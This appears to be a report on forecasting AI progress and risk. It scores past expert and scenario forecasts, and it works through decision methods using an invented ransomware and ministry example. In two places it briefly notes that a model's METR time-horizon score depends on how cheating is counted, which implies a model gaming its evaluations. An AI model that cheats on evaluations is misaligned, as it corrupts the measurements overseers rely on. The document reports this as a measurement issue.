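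The institute's expert panel, LEAP, has produced similar surprises. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model reached the 2030 level by solving five.

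Mathematics is the most extreme case. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. LEAP's median expert did better, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve one of the prize problems by 2040, as Murphy and colleagues reported in November 2025. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. If spread evenly over the 15 years, the experts' 60% would imply a chance of about 4% in the first year. Todd, who is on the panel and considers himself more optimistic than most, had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

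Todd's review covers many more forecasts from the past 18 months, and nearly all of them were too slow. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two passed $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* projected revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion. The heads of AI companies were the main group whose forecasts were too fast. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promise within six months takes six to 18 months. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

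### Why early results exaggerate the error

If AI reaches a level in 2026 that a panel forecast for 2030, reviewers can already count that forecast as too slow, but they have to wait until 2030 to count one as too fast. An early review of the panel's long-range forecasts will therefore find plenty that were too slow and hardly any that were too fast, even if the panel made both errors equally often.

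A fairer test uses only questions whose dates have passed, such as those in the 2025 survey. Of its seven numerical forecasts, five were too low (two only slightly) and two were too high. Forecasts for the three tournament benchmarks were also too low, as was LEAP's forecast that 4% of work would be done with AI's help in 2025 (the actual share was 5.7%). Forecasters seem to have underestimated AI capability since 2022, but by less than the most striking examples suggest.

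Correcting for the error is also risky. Todd says his early forecasts were too slow because he hedged between the long-run trend and the faster trend since 2024, and that he had stopped hedging by the end of 2025. If growth slows in 2027, every forecaster who has made the same correction will predict growth that is too fast.

### A forecast that nobody can score

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast METR's 50% time horizon for the end of the year. The best model measured by then had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by December, and she raised this to a median of 24 because growth might have accelerated. She gave a 60% chance that the result would be between 15 and 40 hours.

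In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), within weeks of her original forecast that it was much too conservative, and guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours by December. But no measurement had yet passed the original forecast's median. The highest in METR's published series is still 17.4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is inside her original range.

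Cotra was probably right to change her mind, because that series effectively stopped in May, when the tests started becoming too easy for the models. The later estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol run from 11 hours, which is below Cotra's range, to more than 270, which is far above it, depending on how METR counts cheating. The ransomware team could also lose its data source, so it should say now which source it will use to score its forecast and what it will use if that source disappears.

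Cotra also forecast whether AI would manage ten specific tasks by the end of 2026, giving five an 80% chance and five a 20% chance. In August, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviewed these forecasts with help from two AI models. AI had finished a Pokémon game, earned a perfect score at the Mathematical Olympiad, and probably made a passable simple video game from a one-paragraph request. It had not organised a wedding. It was unclear whether AI had met the standard of writing a paper for a top mathematics journal, since it had proved new theorems but perhaps couldn't explain them well.

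Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but with only ten questions, her probabilities may still prove well calibrated. On a generous count, AI had managed three of the five tasks she gave an 80% chance and one of the five she gave a 20% chance, with more than four months to go. If it manages one more of the likely tasks and no others, the results will match her probabilities exactly, and her Brier score will be 0.16.

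### Scenarios against models

No study appears to have scored scenarios and quantitative models on the same questions. The closest thing is an overlap, noted by the AI Futures Project, between the forecasts in *AI 2027* and the 2025 survey. Both forecast SWE-bench scores that were too high. On revenue, *AI 2027* was about 10% too low for one company, and the survey was 47% too low for three. But the questions differed, and *AI 2027* was written several months after the date of the survey's starting figures.

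A formal model can also give a wrong forecast when its reasoning is sound. Cotra's biological anchors estimate assumed that progress would come mainly from more computing power and better algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that it was right about this when many critics were wrong, but that its central date, around 2050, was about twenty years too late. "What 2026 Looks Like" drew on Cotra's work and extended the same trends, so its technical successes are partly hers, and comparing the two as rival methods would be misleading.

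The separate records can show which way a group tends to err and on which topics, but not which method is better, because scenario writers choose what to predict and survey respondents answer the questions they are given. A scenario that predicted only near-certain developments would score well without being useful. Quantitative models of misuse have no track record yet. SaferAI published its estimates in December 2025, and nobody has compared them with later losses.

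A fair comparison would be relatively easy to set up. One group would write scenarios and another would build models, both before a fixed date, and a third would draw up 50 questions that neither had seen. The first two groups would then answer every question with a probability, and an outsider would score their answers.

### Why outcomes can't settle forecasts of catastrophe

Suppose one expert puts the yearly risk of some catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 1%. Each year without one slightly favours the first expert, who gave that outcome 99.9% against the second expert's 99%. After n such years, the evidence favours the lower estimate by

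(0.999 / 0.99)ⁿ to 1.

Each year without an event favors an annual risk of 0.1% over one of 1% by a factor of 0.999/0.99. After ten such years, the likelihood ratio is 1.09 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1, a modest standard of proof, would take log 20 / log(0.999/0.99), or about 331 years, and the risk would have to stay constant throughout, which is implausible for AI.

The forecasts of catastrophe from earlier in this report do no better. The table shows how strongly the lower forecast would be favoured if the event did not happen by the given date.

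| Disagreement | Lower forecast | Higher forecast | Evidence if nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2050, expert panel and AI models | 2% | 6% | 1.04 to 1 |
| Human extinction from AI by 2100, superforecasters and experts | 0.4% | 3% | 1.03 to 1 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, sceptical and concerned groups | 0.12% | 20% | 1.25 to 1 |

A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, favoring the higher forecast by at least 3 to 1 in every row, but it would come too late to be useful.

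A forecaster can sometimes collect data faster by observing more places at once. If the dispute is whether each of 100 electricity companies has a 0.1% or a 1% yearly chance of a serious attack, observing all of them provides 331 company-years of data in a little over three years. This works only if the attacks are independent, and one new AI tool could make all the companies vulnerable at once.

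Otherwise, forecasters have to test the steps that lead to the catastrophe. Suppose two analysts agree that, if AI can run a blackout attack unaided, there is a 2% yearly chance that someone uses it to cause one, and that without such AI the risk is negligible. One gives a 50% chance that AI will have this ability within two years, so they put the yearly risk by then at 1%. The other gives 5%, so they put it at 0.1%. If testers then see an AI system carry out the attack on a realistic simulated grid, the evidence favours the first analyst by 10 to 1, and both should raise their risk estimates to 2%. If two years pass without such a demonstration, the evidence favours the second by 1.9 to 1. The analysts learn more from either result than from decades of waiting for a blackout, although neither result tests the 2% figure.

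The method requires the two sides to disagree about something observable. In the persuasion tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no relation to their estimates of existential risk, so the results so far give little reason to favour either side. Some of the questions due in 2030 may distinguish the two sides better. One example from the Forecasting Research Institute is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that human-level AI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

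An indicator also has to still exist when the forecast is scored. The 2025 survey asked about a fourth danger rating, for AI's power to persuade, but OpenAI removed the category in April 2025 and the question lapsed. A company's rating of its own product is a weak indicator anyway, because the company decides when to change it.

The ransomware team is in a better position because ransomware attacks happen all the time. For each quarter until June 2028, it can forecast the number of active gangs, the attempts per gang, the success rate and the average loss, which gives it 24 forecasts with ranges it can score. If attempts per gang keep exceeding their range while the other three quantities stay within theirs, the team will know which part of its model to fix long before the last forecast is due.

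## Combining scenarios and probabilities for a decision

The ransomware team will learn from its quarterly forecasts where its model is wrong, but the people it advises have to decide before most of the results are known. Suppose they are officials at a ministry that could pay for AI-based defences at small firms. They can start the programme now, prepare it and wait for a warning sign, or do nothing. The table gives invented costs up to June 2028, in millions of dollars, including the programme and any losses beyond those expected without AI.

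| Choice | Slow AI progress | Fast AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 30 | 60 |
| Wait for a trigger | 10 | 90 |
| Do nothing | 5 | 200 |

If p is the chance of fast progress, the expected costs are

- act now: 30 + 30p
- wait: 10 + 80p
- do nothing: 5 + 195p.

Doing nothing is cheapest if p is below about 4%, and acting now is cheapest if p is above 40%. Between those values, the ministry should wait.

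The officials therefore don't need an exact probability. If their experts' estimates run from 10% to 30%, waiting is the better choice at every estimate in that range.

A better estimate is worth paying for only if it could move p across one of the two limits. Suppose the current estimate is 35%, so waiting has an expected cost of $38 million, and a study is equally likely to move the estimate to 20% or 50%. At 20% the ministry would still wait, at an expected cost of $26 million. At 50% it would act now, which costs $45 million, because waiting would have an expected cost of $50 million. The average cost with the study is $35.5 million, compared with $38 million without it, so the study is worth up to $2.5 million. A study that could move the estimate only to 32% or 38% would be worth nothing for this decision, because the ministry would wait either way.

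Scenarios can improve the costs in the table or the estimate of p. They can also help the ministry choose when nobody agrees on p.

### Pricing catastrophes that have not happened

The $200 million figure for doing nothing covers only the attacks that somebody has thought of. Relying on past attacks alone risks what Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, mistaking the worst event so far for the worst possible. Carpenter and colleagues base a procedure called *dark speculation* on their idea of writing out catastrophes first. One group writes the stories, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often each would happen and what it would cost.

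The idea comes from an exercise in the US government's terrorism insurance programme, which requires insurers to estimate their losses from invented attacks. In one, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with a specified wind direction. This detail lets insurers check which of the buildings and workers they cover would be in the caesium's path. Insurers estimate only the loss, not the chance of an attack, so the exercise is a precedent for only the easier half of dark speculation.

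Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Each round of their procedure is meant to move one event from the unimagined group to the imagined one:

1. The writers produce a story.
2. The underwriters estimate its yearly rate and its cost.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for events that have really happened.
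4. The organisers add up the results, publish them and start again.

The calculation uses the insurance model introduced earlier, known as a *compound Poisson process*. If λ is an event's yearly rate and ξ is its average loss, the estimate is

expected yearly loss = sum of λξ over observed events + sum of λξ over imagined events.

Carpenter and colleagues call this the *process-knowable risk estimate*, because it leaves out whatever nobody has imagined.

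The ransomware team's forecast of $55.4 million comes from 252 successful attacks a year at an average of $220,000. Suppose the writers add two scenarios. In one, criminals lock thousands of firms at once through an AI accounting assistant they all use. In the other, an attack on a cloud company destroys its customers' backups as well as their files. The underwriters give the accounting attack a rate of 2% a year and a cost of $400 million, which adds $8 million to the expected loss. They give the cloud attack a rate of 0.5% and a cost of $2 billion, which adds $10 million and brings the total to $73.4 million.

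The stories have a much larger effect on how bad a year can get. In this model, the variance of the yearly loss is the sum of λ(σ² + ξ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the loss from a single event. If every event costs exactly its average, the standard deviation of the yearly total is $3.5 million without the two stories and $152 million with them. An insurer that included the stories would raise its premiums by about a third but would have to rethink its reserves completely.

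The stories could also change the ministry's choice. Suppose they add $18 million to the cost of waiting if progress is fast, and that acting now would prevent both attacks. Waiting then costs $108 million in the fast case, and acting now is the cheapest choice when p is above 29%, instead of 40%.

### What the proofs assume

Carpenter and colleagues prove that an analyst who doesn't speculate will underestimate the expected loss. If the analyst would have thought of each imagined event anyway with probability π, the shortfall is (1 − π)λξ per event. If π is 25%, the team's shortfall would be $13.5 million.

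But in the proof, this shortfall is relative to the underwriters' estimate, not the true risk. If the true rates of the two attacks were a tenth of the underwriters' figures, the attacks would add only $1.8 million to the expected loss. The speculating team's estimate would then be $16.2 million too high, while that of an analyst who had thought of neither attack would be $1.8 million too low.

The model allows for errors in the estimated losses but assumes that they average out to zero. This is doubtful when all the underwriters have read the same alarming story and no real event can correct them. The proofs also assume that catastrophes arrive independently. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that attacks may come in bursts after criminals discover a new flaw, and that one disaster can set off another. They expect their main conclusion to hold in these cases, but the $152 million figure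 would be too low.

Separating the writers from the underwriters gives some protection against exaggeration, since underwriters can give a frightening story a rate close to zero. But a bomb on an exact corner at an exact hour has almost no chance of happening, so underwriters have to estimate the rate for a class of similar attacks, and the paper does not specify how wide that class should be. If the accounting attack and the cloud attack belong to overlapping classes, adding their expected losses counts some attacks twice.

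The stories may be more useful than the prices. Carpenter and colleagues want each story to include a point where somebody could have prevented the disaster. In one example, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent, and monitoring of the AI system gives security agencies time to check laboratories. But publishing the stories could give attackers ideas, so the organisers might have to keep some secret, which would make outside review harder.

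The paper includes no trial of the procedure. An insurer could reasonably use it to find gaps in its list of risks, but should treat the resulting rates as rough opinions.

### Short-term questions that separate scenarios

Dark speculation estimates a cost for each scenario, but the ministry also needs to know which scenario it is heading towards. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2021; first published 2020) proposes combining scenarios with probabilistic forecasts. Planners derive several short-term questions from each scenario, ask forecasters for probabilities, and track which scenario the forecasts best fit.

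RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus have turned this idea into a procedure, which Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman describe in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*. Planners break each scenario into the forces that drive it and the signals that would reveal those forces. They then turn the signals into questions with definite answers and keep the questions most likely to affect a decision. They revise the scenarios as the forecasts change, and re-examine their assumptions when an answer surprises them.

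Suppose the ministry puts the chance of fast progress at 25%, and the team chooses two questions that will have answers by June 2027. The first is whether an AI system will break into a new, harder simulated network without help. The team thinks the chance is 70% if progress is fast and 35% if it is slow. The second is whether the number of attempts by gangs will exceed the top of the team's range for two quarters in a row. The team puts that chance at 60% if progress is fast and 20% if it is slow.

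A yes to the network question doubles the odds of fast progress, because a yes is twice as likely if progress is fast (70%) as if it is not (35%). A yes to the attempts question triples the odds. The odds start at 1 to 3, so a yes to both questions raises them to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

| Answers | Chance of fast progress | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 67% | Act now |
| Yes to attempts only | 32% | Wait |
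| Yes to network only | 25% | Wait |
| No to both | 7% | Wait |

The 67% is based on the assumption that the two answers are independent once the speed of progress is known. If gangs make more attempts because they are using the same model that broke into the network, the answers provide some of the same evidence, so the true figure is lower.

The ministry can use forecasts to estimate p before the answers arrive. If forecasters put the chance of a yes to the attempts question at 40%, then 0.6p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.4, so p is 50%, which would justify acting now. However, a forecast of 36% would imply a p of only 40%, so a four-point error in the forecast shifts p by ten points. If the scenarios differed by only ten points on the question, the same error would shift p by 40 points. The best questions are therefore those whose probability of a yes differs widely between the scenarios.

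This method uses forecasters on the short-term questions where they have a measurable record. Its weak point is the link from the questions to the scenarios, because the team's 70% and 35% are hard to check. It also works badly for scenarios that look alike until late, as those in the disputes over extinction risk do. The calculation always favours one of the listed scenarios, even if reality resembles none of them. If something happens that was very unlikely under every scenario, the team should write a new scenario before it updates any probabilities.

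### Choosing without an agreed probability

Sometimes the experts will still disagree about p when the ministry has to choose. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) warns that policymakers then tend to get stuck arguing about assumptions or adopt a plan that fails if its forecast is wrong. It recommends *robust decision-making*, a method that Lempert and Popper began developing at RAND in the early 1990s for problems such as climate change and the end of communism in eastern Europe.

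Lempert (2019) describes in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* how analysts use computers to test strategies against many plausible futures instead of trying to predict better. Lempert and Popper look for actions that perform reasonably well compared with the alternatives, whatever happens. One way to quantify this comparison is to calculate *regret*, which is how much worse a choice performs in a given future than the best choice for that future.

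| Choice | Regret if slow | Regret if fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Wait for a trigger | 5 | 30 | 30 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 140 | 140 |

Under the *minimax regret* rule, the ministry chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is acting now. The rule ignores p. If p is 10%, acting now has an expected cost of $33 million, compared with $18 million for waiting, so the ministry would pay $15 million more on average to avoid a larger regret.

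Adding an option that the rule rejects can also change its choice among the others. Suppose someone suggests cancelling an existing security scheme, which would save $2 million if progress is slow and cost $400 million if it is fast. The rule rejects this option, but the best possible result in the slow case becomes a saving of $2 million, which raises the largest regret from acting now to $32 million. The largest regret from waiting is still $30 million, so the rule switches to waiting. The ministry should rely on minimax regret only when the result survives reasonable changes to the list of options. Here, it clearly rules out doing nothing but doesn't settle the choice between acting now and waiting.

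Two scenarios are also too few to test a policy well. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* suggests generating thousands and designing policies that do well in almost all of them. Suppose the ministry can't afford to lose more than $70 million, and each option's cost rises linearly with the speed of progress. Acting now is affordable at every speed. Waiting is unaffordable in the fastest quarter of the range, and doing nothing is unaffordable in the fastest two-thirds. The speeds may not be equally likely, so waiting doesn't necessarily have a 75% chance of being affordable. Analysts who count successes across thousands of scenarios can easily mistake the share of successes for a probability, and their choice of scenarios also affects the count.

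Such tests are most useful for finding out why a strategy fails. Waiting, for instance, depends on a timely warning. Suppose that in the fast case waiting costs $70 million if the warning comes in time and $205 million if it comes too late. The $90 million in the original table corresponds to about a 15% chance of a late warning. If that chance is 50%, waiting costs $137.5 million in the fast case, and it is the cheapest choice only when p is between about 7% and 21%. The ministry may therefore gain more from a better warning system than from a better estimate of p.

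Sarma and colleagues also favour measures that are useful however fast AI progresses, such as building the expertise to test AI systems. They raise two objections to the common argument that preparing too little for advanced AI does more harm than preparing too much. Hasty rules can burden small companies and obstruct defensive uses of AI, and the argument, taken to extremes, can justify almost any spending.

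### Choosing a trigger

A *trigger* is an observation, chosen in advance, that makes planners revise a forecast or change course. Sarma and colleagues suggest one in addition to the earlier threshold of AI automating more than half of AI research. When AI can independently complete software projects of several weeks, they suggest revising scenarios that assume slow progress.

It is hard to tell whether AI has already met the software condition, because GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depends heavily on how METR scores cheating. The research condition is also hard to assess, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind measure the automated share differently. A usable trigger has to specify the measure, the threshold and who decides whether AI has reached it.

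The ministry also has to act early enough for the defences to be in place when they are needed. Suppose small firms would need six months to install them, and attacks become dangerous once AI has a time horizon of 240 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows 2.8-fold in six months, so the ministry has to act when it reaches 85 hours. If testers need another two months to publish their results, the ministry has to act when the published horizon reaches 60 hours. AI can also start succeeding at a particular attack suddenly, so the ministry should watch partial progress on simulated networks as well as the horizon.

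Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such indicators as trip wires that automatically trigger a response. AI has passed professional exams and saturated difficult tests without causing dramatic policy changes. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute what the thresholds mean, and that the right response depends on the circumstances. They would instead use indicators to organise regular assessments.

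This is sensible for national strategy but too loose for the ministry's choice, because waiting saves money only if the ministry acts when the trigger occurs. A workable compromise is to make the review automatic and approve the budget in advance, while leaving the details of the response open.

Reviews also have to be frequent. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues wrote that AI had limited ability to carry out complex operations on its own in sensitive areas such as cybersecurity. By December, OpenAI's newest models had beaten the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network.

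The right trigger depends on the harm. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what AI can demonstrably do, since a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even before it goes on sale. Help for displaced workers can wait for measurable effects on jobs, if governments have set up the programmes beforehand.

### What the EU asks of AI developers

The EU's code of practice for the most advanced AI models is voluntary, but it turns several of these methods into commitments. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company that signs it agrees to:

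- write scenarios for each large-scale risk it identifies
- use those scenarios to model the risk, and estimate the probability and severity of harm
- define measurable risk tiers based on what its models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached
- estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached
- reassess its safety framework at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, and sooner after events such as a serious incident or near miss that reveals an unacceptable risk.

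The estimate of when a model will exceed the highest tier is a capability forecast. It can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other companies. The company has to explain the forecast's assumptions and uncertainties. When it reassesses its framework, it also has to consider how it expects to develop and sell its models over the following 12 months. METR (2025) published a sample framework with a section for this estimate, although METR doesn't consider the sample state of the art.

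The code lets a company express a risk estimate as a probability distribution or simply call the risk "moderate". The second form would be little help to the ministry, which needs to know whether p is above or below 40%. However, the code does require a safety margin that allows for how accurate similar assessments have been in the past, which gives companies a reason to track the accuracy of their forecasts.

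Somebody also has to check the forecasts. When the Commission published the code in July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter complained that nobody at the EU's AI Office had the job of following the latest AI developments. They asked for a foresight unit staffed by people with a strong record of technical work on advanced AI. Without one, officials would have to rely heavily on the companies' own estimates of how soon their models will become dangerous.

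### Matching the method to the missing data

The best combination of methods depends on which data are missing.

| Shortage | Suitable method | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Few observations | Extend a trend, with a wide range and more than one measure | The test saturates or the trend bends |
| No events | Model the steps of the attack, using expert estimates | The result mostly reflects the experts' shared assumptions |
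| A changing process | Make conditional forecasts and update them with short-term questions and triggers | The warning comes too late |
| Events nobody has listed | Write scenarios, have a separate group price them, and choose robust measures | Vivid stories get too much weight, and other dangers stay off the list |

Many decisions involve several of these shortages at once. For ransomware, the team has data on plenty of past attacks, but the process behind them is changing, so it should put most of its effort into quarterly forecasts and a reliable trigger. For the blackout, it has no past events to count and might get no warning before the attack, so the ministry should model the steps to find the weakest defences and pay now for precautions that would be worth their cost even at the low end of the experts' estimates.
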